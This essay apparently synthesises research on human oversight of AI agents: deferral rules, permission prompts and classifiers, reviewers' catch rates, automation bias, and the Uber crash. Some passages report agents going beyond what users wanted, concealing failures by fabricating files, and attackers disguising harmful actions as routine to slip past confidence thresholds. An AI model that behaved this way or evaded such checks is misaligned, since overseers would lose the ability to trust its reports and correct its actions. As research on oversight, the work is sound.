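AI agents make real-time oversight especially difficult. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If she approves every message, she gains little by delegating. If she only reviews overall patterns, she may learn of a breach of confidence after the message has gone out. The paper proposes that she set rules, values and *escalation conditions* beforehand, so that the agent alerts her when one of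 these conditions arises. She then inspects its work and revises the rules.

Some software developers already work in a similar way. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), they give agents limits before delegating a task and draft plans with them. Developers still "never know" for certain what an agent will do, so some confine it to a sandbox, an environment cut off from anything it could damage. If a person steps in only when escalation conditions are met, her usefulness depends on how well those conditions were chosen.

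### Which actions should reach a person?

Systems usually follow simple rules for when to involve a person. In *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents and people, an agent requests help when its confidence in the next action falls below a threshold, when the action is irreversible, or when it gets stuck in a loop. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that always blocks certain dangerous actions, automatically allows certain low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. Many people have no fixed rule for when to check an agent's work. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of the software practitioners surveyed reviewed changes step by step, and those interviewed tended to watch less closely as they grew more confident in the agent.

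Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a reviewer checks them all. If she catches 80% of the harmful actions, she stops 80 and lets 20 through. If she also wrongly stops 5% of the harmless actions, she blocks 495 of the 9,900.

Now suppose a program ranks the actions by risk and sends the reviewer only the riskiest 1,000, which contain 90 of the harmful ones. At the same 80% catch rate, she stops 72 and misses 18. The ten she never sees also go through, so 28 harmful actions run. But she has a tenth of the work, and if the lighter load raises her catch rate to 90%, she misses only nine and 19 harmful actions run.

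| Arrangement | Actions reviewed | Harmful actions that run | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything, 80% catch rate | 10,000 | 20 | 495 |
| Review the riskiest 1,000, 80% catch rate | 1,000 | 28 | about 46 |
| Review the riskiest 1,000, 90% catch rate | 1,000 | 19 | about 46 |

Selective review lets fewer harms through only if the reviewer's catch rate rises above about 89%. Measured catch rates are often far below that, and a shorter queue may not raise them enough. Selective review still reduces work and false alarms even if the catch rate doesn't improve.

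### The deferral rule

A deferral rule decides whether a particular action deserves a review by weighing the possible harm against the burden of reviews and mistaken refusals. Let *p* be the chance that the action is harmful and *L* the loss if a harmful action runs. Without a review, the expected loss is *p·L*.

With a review, the company pays the reviewer's cost, *c*. The reviewer catches a harmful action with probability *d*, so the expected loss from harms that she misses is *p·(1 − d)·L*. If the action is harmless, which has probability *1 − p*, she wrongly stops it with probability *f*, at a cost of *B*. The total is *c + p·(1 − d)·L + f·(1 − p)·B*. A review is worthwhile when this total is smaller than *p·L*, which simplifies to:

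**d·p·L > c + f·(1 − p)·B**

The left side is the harm the review is expected to prevent, and the right side is the burden of the review, including false alarms.

Suppose a review costs $2, a harmful action causes $1,000 of damage, and a wrongful stop costs $40. If reviewers catch 80% of harmful actions and wrongly stop 5% of safe ones, a review saves more than it costs when the chance of harm exceeds about 0.5%. Each review costs about $4 once the expected cost of wrongful stops is included. In the example above, the riskiest 1,000 actions have an average risk of 9%, so reviewing one prevents $72 of expected damage. The other 9,000 have an average risk of 0.11%, so reviewing one prevents only 89 cents.

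The rule depends on how good the reviewer is. If she caught only 13.6% of harmful actions, the share of Willison's participants who refused the planted command, a review would not pay for itself until the risk reached about 2.9%. Less risky actions could still cause harm, but a review is a poor way to protect against them, so the company should look for a better one. Forbidding riskier actions may be cheaper than reviewing them. At a risk of 9%, blocking an action would cost about $36 on average, compared with $82 for a review by this weak reviewer and $90 for letting the action run.

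*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a simpler version of the rule, which gives every action the same expected harm and assumes in effect that reviewers make no mistakes. A company should then review every action if the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of a review, and none otherwise. This changes when unreviewed actions build on one another and spread errors. In the book's example, the expected harm from an action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, yet the best policy is to review about a fifth of all actions.

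The rule also treats each action separately, so it doesn't account for how each extra review leaves a person less attention for the others. Suppose the damage from a harmful action rises to $10,000. Under the rule, a person would now review all 10,000 actions, at a total expected cost of about $240,000, including the harm that gets through. But if reviewing only the riskiest 1,000 raises the catch rate to 90%, the total is about $194,000.

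Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study this competition. In their model, several agents share one person, and each can search for a missing fact, ask her, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. An agent's uncertainty alone doesn't settle whether it should ask. If it has plenty of other work, it may do better to ask early, since the person can answer in the meantime. Which question she should answer first depends on all the others waiting, so scoring each agent separately cannot always produce the best order. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the agents know the relevant probabilities.

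### Learning to defer

The rule also has to account for how well the person would do on each kind of case. A confidence threshold doesn't do this, because low confidence suggests that the machine may be wrong but not that the person will be right.

*Learning to defer* means training the system to judge when a person is likely to do better than the machine. The system learns from past cases for which developers have the correct answer, the machine's answer and the person's answer. It then passes on the cases where the person is likely to do better by enough to justify her time. Suppose a head-scan tool is right about 70% of blurred images and the radiologist about 65%. A confidence threshold would send her those images, but a learned rule would not. For patients who have had brain surgery, the tool might be right 90% of the time and the radiologist 98%. The learned rule could then pass those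 scans to her even when the tool's confidence score is high.

He and colleagues cite earlier research in which systems that defer to people improved accuracy and fairness. They also note that teams have benefited more consistently when the AI decides what to hand over than when people do. The main practical difficulty is that the record of human decisions describes particular people under particular conditions, so it becomes unreliable if a hospital hires new staff or the system starts sending people only the hardest cases.

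Sterz and colleagues describe a related method, conformal prediction, that does not need such a record to decide when to hand a case to a person. The program produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the program acts on it. If there are several, a person chooses among them, and limiting the person to these answers has improved accuracy on some tasks. The chosen probability holds on average for cases like those used to set up the method, so it may not hold for images from a new scanner. If the only answer in a set is wrong, the program acts on it without a person reviewing it.

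### When the system's own risk estimate is wrong

All of these methods rely on an estimate of risk or uncertainty. If the system overestimates the risk, a person wastes time reviewing harmless actions and wrongly stops some of them. She never sees the actions whose risk it underestimates. Suppose the true chance of harm is 2% but the system reports 0.1%. With the costs above, a review would cost about $4 and prevent $16 of expected damage, but the rule lets the action run without one.

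In the example with 10,000 actions, selective review had a narrow advantage. With a catch rate of 90%, it beats reviewing everything only if the riskiest 1,000 actions include at least 89 of the 100 harmful ones. If they include only 60, the reviewer never sees the other 40 and could not stop them even if she were perfect. She also misses six of the 60, so 46 harmful actions run in total.

The head-scan tool could fail in the same way. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly calibrated confidence scores can lead radiologists to trust the tool too much or too little, and that a missed bleed can falsely reassure those who rely on it to pick out urgent cases. The tool's error can then weaken the human review, because the radiologist may look less carefully at a scan that was not flagged.

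Like displayed uncertainty, a threshold based on an agent's own confidence misses any mistake that the agent doesn't recognise, such as confusing a test database with the live one. Attackers can exploit this by making a harmful action look routine. Combining the threshold with a rule that doesn't depend on confidence is safer. *A2H*, for example, always requires approval for certain irreversible actions. A fixed list of actions also has gaps, since a harmless-looking command can start a script that deletes files.

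Somebody also has to check the actions that the system rated as safe. In the example, a random tenth of the 9,000 unreviewed actions would contain one harmful action on average if the ranking had missed ten, and four if it had missed 40. A single audit could easily fail to distinguish these cases because of chance, so the staff responsible for systemic oversight would need to combine the results of several audits.

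## How often do human reviewers catch an AI system's errors?

The deferral examples assumed reviewers who catch 80% or 90% of harmful actions. In the test with the planted command, people caught 13.6%. Anthropic published that test in August 2026 to support a change to its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent had asked the user for permission before running a command. Under the new default, auto mode, a classifier model that sorts commands into safe and dangerous decides whether a command can run.

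### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about what they approved. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

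Only 143 testers refused. With this many participants, chance could move the 13.6% by about two percentage points either way. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The published totals also show how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the testers and the classifier to approve each command would have raised the catch rate only slightly, from 89.0% for the classifier alone to 89.6%, because the testers noticed very little that the classifier missed.

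The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Under the deferral rule, with the same costs as before, a tester's review is worthwhile early in a session if the risk of harm exceeds about 2.3%. After 50 prompts, the risk has to exceed 7.7%. Some of the decline may have another cause. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point, and people who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach the fiftieth.

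The testers had no projects of their own at risk. A developer whose customers' data is at stake might read more carefully, though she might also be in more of a hurry. The testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. Each saw only one dangerous command, an obvious one, so the study provides little evidence about subtler dangers. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the classifier the default.

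A larger gap is that the published results do not show how many harmless commands the testers refused, so their false alarm rate is unknown. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

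### What users approve in their own work

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This looks worrying mainly because most people in the experiment also approved a command they should have refused; the approval rate by itself is not a sign of carelessness.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, which shows that they engage with plans. Each plan describes the work in terms of the user's goal and comes before the agent has done anything. The 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors, because they can also reject a plan when they would prefer another approach.

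The approval figures also exclude commands that run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. Some users who appear to be in the loop have therefore already opted out of reviewing commands before they run.

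Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage such as deleting rows from a live database. A second score recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

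Unlike the experiment, this evidence comes from people's own projects. But users chose their own settings, so the groups may differ in other ways. For example, those who approve commands by hand may do so because their work is riskier. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they are not rates of harm in ordinary use.

*Let the Agent Do It?* describes a smaller experiment by Yan, with results similar to those of the planted-command experiment. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved actions one by one, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The rules blocked the least overreach, and a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

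### The shortcuts developers take

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports a similar pattern among 17 experienced developers, whom Microsoft researchers interviewed in July and August 2025. Besides setting limits and drafting plans beforehand, the developers could watch an agent as it worked or review the result afterwards, but they rarely watched. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and those who did mostly skimmed it. They preferred to give the agent small tasks and check the finished code. When they caught a mistake midway, redirecting the agent often failed, and one developer found it better to stop, rewrite the instructions and start again.

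Reviewing the result is also hard. Agents write a great deal of code, and developers understand it less well than code they wrote themselves. When they ask the agent to fix one fault, it may change other parts too, so they have to check everything again. The study found four shortcuts that make this manageable:

- Developers check the agent's plan and assume that it followed the plan.
- They treat code as correct if it passes its tests.
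- They skim the code, the agent's explanation or its summary of changes for anything odd.
- When they don't know the subject, they trust the agent.

One developer used the last of these for a whole feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another developer gave the same task to two agents and trusted the result more if they agreed.

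The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody could inspect everything an agent does. Some developers also adjusted their effort to the stakes. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system. The study had 17 participants, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, so it can't show how common each habit is. It also did not measure how many errors developers missed because of these habits.

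The experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) comes close to testing the second shortcut. In it, 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent while sensors tracked their gaze and heart rate. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a "silent" fault that the checks didn't catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent faults, and they were often highly confident when they missed them.

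Many of these participants were active but still missed the fault. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed it, and others produced evidence of it but misread that evidence. Counting how often a reviewer clicks, scrolls or runs tests would therefore be a misleading measure of her oversight. Dissanayake and colleagues had also interviewed 12 regular AI users, several of whom did not realise that they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong. One said that finding a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it", but a silent fault would not alert a reviewer in this way.

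### Do people and AI do better together?

Outside coding, researchers have run hundreds of experiments on whether a person and an AI system together outperform either one alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 of these experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, in a meta-analysis. They compared each human-AI combination with whichever did better alone, the human or the AI.

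On average, the combination of people and AI did worse, with an effect size of −0.23. An effect size is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of the spread in the results, which lets researchers compare tasks scored in different ways. If exam marks had a standard deviation of ten points, an effect of −0.23 would be a loss of 2.3 points. The estimate is based on 370 effect sizes, with a range of statistical uncertainty from −0.39 to −0.07. The combinations did better than people working alone, by 0.64, but in many experiments the AI alone would have done better still.

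Whether a combination gained or lost depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 on average. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments shows both outcomes with the same design and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
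| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI. People who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews would have little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong. The hypothesis matters for oversight because in over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. If it is right, reading an agent's code is a doubtful check when the reader is unfamiliar with the programming language.

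Results also varied by task, with combinations losing 0.27 on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, which include approving or refusing a command. They gained 0.19 on average on tasks where people created something, such as text or an image, but this estimate comes from only 34 effects and the true figure could be zero. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

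All of these studies predate current models. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, points out that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. Despite that result, the same team's update suggests that newer systems are not easier to work with. The update, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covered experiments with generative AI and had almost no overlap with the earlier set. Across 420 papers and 1,955 effects, people did better with AI than without it, by 0.53. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, with an average effect of −0.35 across 171 effects.

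Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The experiments being compared also differed in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement. AI agents also did most of the reviewing for the update, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage. But the negative result agrees with the one they reached two years earlier using conventional methods.

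Some AI agents are exceptions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite studies of three systems, including Magentic-UI, in which agents performed better with people steering them than on their own. This fits the pattern if the people were better at the tasks than the agents, or at least knew better than the agents what they themselves wanted. The benefit of steering may not last as agents improve.

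### Why average performance is not safety

Human review can make a system safer even when it lowers average accuracy. In the imaginary week from the start, an agent proposes 1,000 commands, 10 of them harmful, and a reviewer stops 8 of the harmful ones and 99 harmless ones. She makes the right decision 899 times. Without her, every command would run, which would be the right decision 990 times, so her review lowers average accuracy by about nine percentage points.

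She also prevents eight of the ten harms. With the costs used for the deferral rule, that saves $8,000 in damage, while her reviews cost $2,000 and her false alarms $3,960. The company is better off by about $2,000 even though its accuracy has fallen. Conversely, a reviewer who corrected hundreds of spelling mistakes but missed one database deletion would raise average accuracy while failing at the most important part of the job.

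The meta-analyses pool measures such as accuracy, speed and quality, so they cannot separate these cases. They are good evidence against assuming that a person working with an AI must do better than the AI alone. To learn about safety, researchers need to count the errors that people correct, miss or introduce.

### Risk scores in criminal courts

*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) studied how people use an algorithm's predictions about criminal defendants. Many American courts use an algorithm to estimate the risk that a defendant released before trial will be arrested again or fail to appear in court. A judge sees the score and decides whether to release the defendant. In the experiment, 554 members of the public each estimated this risk for 25 real defendants whose later behaviour was on record. Some participants also saw an algorithm's score.

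Without the algorithm's risk score, people wrongly put the risk at 50% or more for 17.7% of the defendants who went on to comply. With the score, this fell to 14.8%, still higher than the algorithm's own rate of 10.1%. Only about a quarter of the people who saw the score outperformed it over their 25 cases.

About half of the participants who described their method started from the algorithm's score and adjusted it. They didn't know when the score was wrong, so they couldn't adjust it well. Their ratings of the algorithm's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on the cases they saw. Participants also misjudged their own performance, as those who were more confident performed worse.

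Participants also raised the risk above the algorithm's estimate more often for black defendants (30%) than for white ones (22%). They were reacting to details such as previous arrests, which were more common among the black defendants and which the algorithm had already counted. Once Green and Chen accounted for other facts in the profile, race itself did not explain the difference. A court that adds a person to correct an algorithm's bias could therefore increase that bias.

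Better presentation of the algorithm's score helped only a little. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports a larger experiment in which 1,156 people judged defendants and 732 judged loan applications. Some saw the score alone, while others also got an explanation, had the score filled in as the default answer, or learned the true outcome after each case. People predicted best when they had to make their own estimate before seeing the score, much like the cognitive forcing that Buçinca and her colleagues tested. But in every condition, people were unable to judge how accurate the algorithm was or rely on it more when it was right, and racial bias persisted.

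The participants were not judges, who may behave differently. In 2011, Kentucky required its judges to consider a risk score in every decision about release before trial. The algorithm recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants, but the rate of such releases rose only slightly, to 35%, and then gradually fell back. The judges frequently overruled the algorithm, but the release rates don't show how often they were right to do so.

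### Wrong advice in medicine

Professionals with years of training also follow bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists were shown suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

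*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is close to a catch rate, and it shows that experience helped a great deal. But even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The three groups performed almost the same when the suggestion was correct, so a hospital that tested its staff only on a tool's correct outputs would not learn which of them could catch its mistakes.

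Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of these mammograms the radiologists would have misread without one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a study that fills part of this gap. In it, 223 health professionals made simulated diagnoses. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy below its unaided level, while correct advice made them much more likely to be right.

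Most advice from a good tool is correct, so the overall effect can be positive even when people follow its mistakes. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* found that radiologists reading brain scans changed about a quarter of their diagnoses after getting help from the language model DeepSeek-R1. Out of every 128 changes, 104 corrected an error and 24 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The share of correct diagnoses rose from about 77% to 93%.

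Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a chatbot scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it. Doctors who rely on their own judgement can reject correct suggestions as well as wrong ones, so a hospital that only urges them to be more sceptical may reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

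People in these experiments seem to catch a larger share of errors when errors are common and they are looking for them. Anthropic's testers had one dangerous command per session and caught 14% of them. The radiologists had 12 wrong suggestions out of 40 and caught between 20% and 46% of them, depending on experience. In the third trace study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, half of the agent's answers were wrong, checking them was the participants' only task, and they caught 54% of the errors. The tasks and the people differed too much to establish this pattern, so the results only suggest it. A developer approving commands at work is most like Anthropic's testers, because harmful commands are rare and she is trying to get something else done.

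## Why do capable supervisors fail?

Many of the people who missed errors in these experiments were good at their jobs. Technology companies often blame such misses on the person involved. Chiodo and colleagues report that one of them, who advised more than 25 AI start-ups on ethics between 2020 and 2022, repeatedly heard that a given problem would be "human error" and so not the company's responsibility. The start-ups understood well how their technology might fail but were less sure how people would work with it.

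"Human error" can cover very different failures, so Chiodo and colleagues divide them into five categories: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person and outside pressure. Their account of the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral shows why these distinctions help. The alarm system detected the fire but sent the monitoring office only a short message without the exact location (interface). The employee on duty was on his third day in the job and working unsupervised (workflow). French fire alarms don't call the fire brigade automatically (outside pressure), so a guard had to make the six-minute climb to the attic to check. He went up the wrong staircase, to the attic of the building next door. More than 30 minutes passed between the first alarm and the call to the fire brigade.

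Chiodo and colleagues developed the categories from this advisory work, then compared them with published research. The categories work as a checklist, but they can't show which failures are most common.

### The Uber crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was on the loop in the driver's seat. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

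| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and never predicts that she will cross its path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
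| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Takes the steering wheel |

The software discarded its record of Herzberg's movements each time it reclassified her, so it could not tell that she was crossing. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

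Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Uber relied on the operator to act during that second, but the car gave her no alert. If the car could not avoid the crash within its braking limit after the delay, it would not brake hard to soften the impact.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. To stop in time, the operator had to brake fully about two seconds before impact. The car had not yet detected an emergency at that point, so an operator who waited for its warning would have braked too late.

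The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming perfect sensors. The Volvo braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

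### What failed besides the operator

The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her personal phone distracted her. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said she was instead reading a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had earlier told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but its data showed no such use.

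Chiodo and colleagues list fatigue among the causes, but the NTSB found no evidence of it. They may mean the effect of 19 minutes with almost nothing to do. The NTSB calls a related problem automation complacency, in which people pay too little attention to a system, typically because it rarely fails.

The workflow made such a lapse more likely and more dangerous. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second operator from each car, which allowed it to test more cars. The remaining operator had to watch the road and record unusual events on the tablet. A camera filmed each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's videos before the crash, and Uber had rewarded her for her overall performance in the last quarter of 2017.

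The interface also failed. The car sounded no alarm when it detected the emergency, and the camera recorded the operator looking away but alerted no one. Chiodo and colleagues also fault the warning that came 0.2 seconds before impact, which left almost no time to react. An attentive operator would not have needed the warning, but Uber knew that operators might not always be attentive, which is why it had installed the camera.

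The NTSB listed contributing factors outside Uber. Arizona required no safety review for tests with a person in the car, and Herzberg chose to cross away from a crosswalk, possibly with her judgement impaired by drugs. Chiodo and colleagues classify the law's treatment of Uber after the crash as outside pressure. That treatment may affect how carefully other companies behave, but it cannot have caused the crash.

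Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR). Uber faced no criminal charges. A prosecutor from another county, who took the case because of a potential conflict of interest, had found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (WAMC, 2019). Uber did settle with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019), so Chiodo and colleagues' conclusion that the law did not hold Uber accountable at all is too strong if it includes civil claims.

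### The irony of automation

Vasquez had completed Uber's training and ridden the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB ruled out inexperience as a factor. Uneventful practice may even have made her less careful. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail.

Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise her argument that as a machine takes over more of the work, its operators lose skill and awareness of what is happening, so they are least prepared when they are most needed. Operators can lose awareness within minutes, as happened in Tempe, though skill would take longer to fade.

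Despite this irony, better machines can still be safer, but harm may fall by less than mistakes do. Suppose a car makes 100 dangerous mistakes a year and its operator catches 80, so 20 cause harm. Better software then cuts the mistakes to 20, but the operator has become less watchful and catches only six, so 14 cause harm. An 80% cut in mistakes has reduced harm by only 30%. If the company had assumed that the operator would still catch 80% of mistakes, it would have expected only four to cause harm.

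Frequent false alarms can also make people less careful. In April 2025, an AI scanner flagged two men entering the Melbourne Cricket Ground, but nobody checked them with a metal-detecting wand, and they carried firearms inside. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that the guards may have lost faith in the scanner because it kept flagging harmless people.

### Do doctors lose skill after using AI?

The most direct evidence on whether skill fades comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, including adenomas, which can become cancerous. An AI system can mark suspected polyps on the screen as the doctor works. To see whether the doctor's own skill has changed, researchers compare colonoscopies done without AI before and after a period of using it.

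*Augmentation or erosion?* reports a 2025 study in Poland in which doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards, a relative fall of about a fifth. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other explanations, such as a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

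| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results after using AI differed significantly from those before. A small loss of skill is possible, but a fall as steep as the one in Poland would lie just outside the trial's range of statistical uncertainty.

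The two studies don't quite contradict each other. An earlier trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?* found that AI helps mainly with small adenomas, but the Norwegian trial did not count polyps under 5 mm, so a decline in detecting the smallest polyps could have gone unnoticed. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never came to depend on it. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed few colonoscopies after using AI, one only 14.

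Together, the studies suggest that skill can fade but doesn't always. They measure how well doctors find polyps themselves, which is only part of supervising an AI system. A doctor who has lost that skill would struggle to notice a polyp that the AI missed, but might still recognise a false alarm.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument rests on four premises, some much better supported than others.

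Reliable oversight is thought to take attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task. The mammography experiment supports this, since experience helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions. But knowledge is not enough, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

Next, they argue that supervising agents strains these abilities. A user has to pursue her own goal while judging each of the agent's actions, and the agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than she can read them. The evidence for this is also good. The testers refused less often as a session went on, and experienced developers take shortcuts. The record she reads may also be getting less useful, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

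The evidence is weaker that prolonged use of AI erodes these abilities rather than just tiring people. Besides studies of lost skill, Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' accounts of their own declining attention and an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less brain connectivity. Brain connectivity during essay writing is very indirect evidence of someone's ability to catch an agent's mistake. Much of the evidence also concerns people who use AI to do a task, not people who supervise it. Mitchell and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that an agent's user is usually also its overseer. A specialist who only reviews agents' work might not lose skill in the same way, though.

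Mitchell and colleagues' last premise is that a feedback loop could develop. A tired overseer approves too readily, developers treat her approvals as signs of success, and training then favours confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to approve. Users do prefer chatbots that agree with them, and agents have concealed failures by fabricating files, but this evidence supports only parts of the loop and doesn't show that the whole loop operates.

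They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The Norwegian trial gives the objection a little support, since the doctors in it used AI without a measurable loss of skill. The testers' decline within a session is evidence against quick adaptation, but it can't show what would happen over years.

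The argument is therefore a valid criticism of how companies now ask people to supervise agents. But the slogan is stronger than the evidence supports, because a tired overseer may recover after a night's sleep.

### More decisions than people can check

Even alert experts can't review a decision properly if they have too little time. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven, an AI-enabled military system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours (Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, November 2026).

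At that rate, a single team checking every target would have had about 86 seconds for each. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour, and staff may have checked some targets in advance. The total alone therefore doesn't show that the reviews were careless. To judge them, an investigator would need to know how many people checked each target, how long they took and how many targets they rejected.

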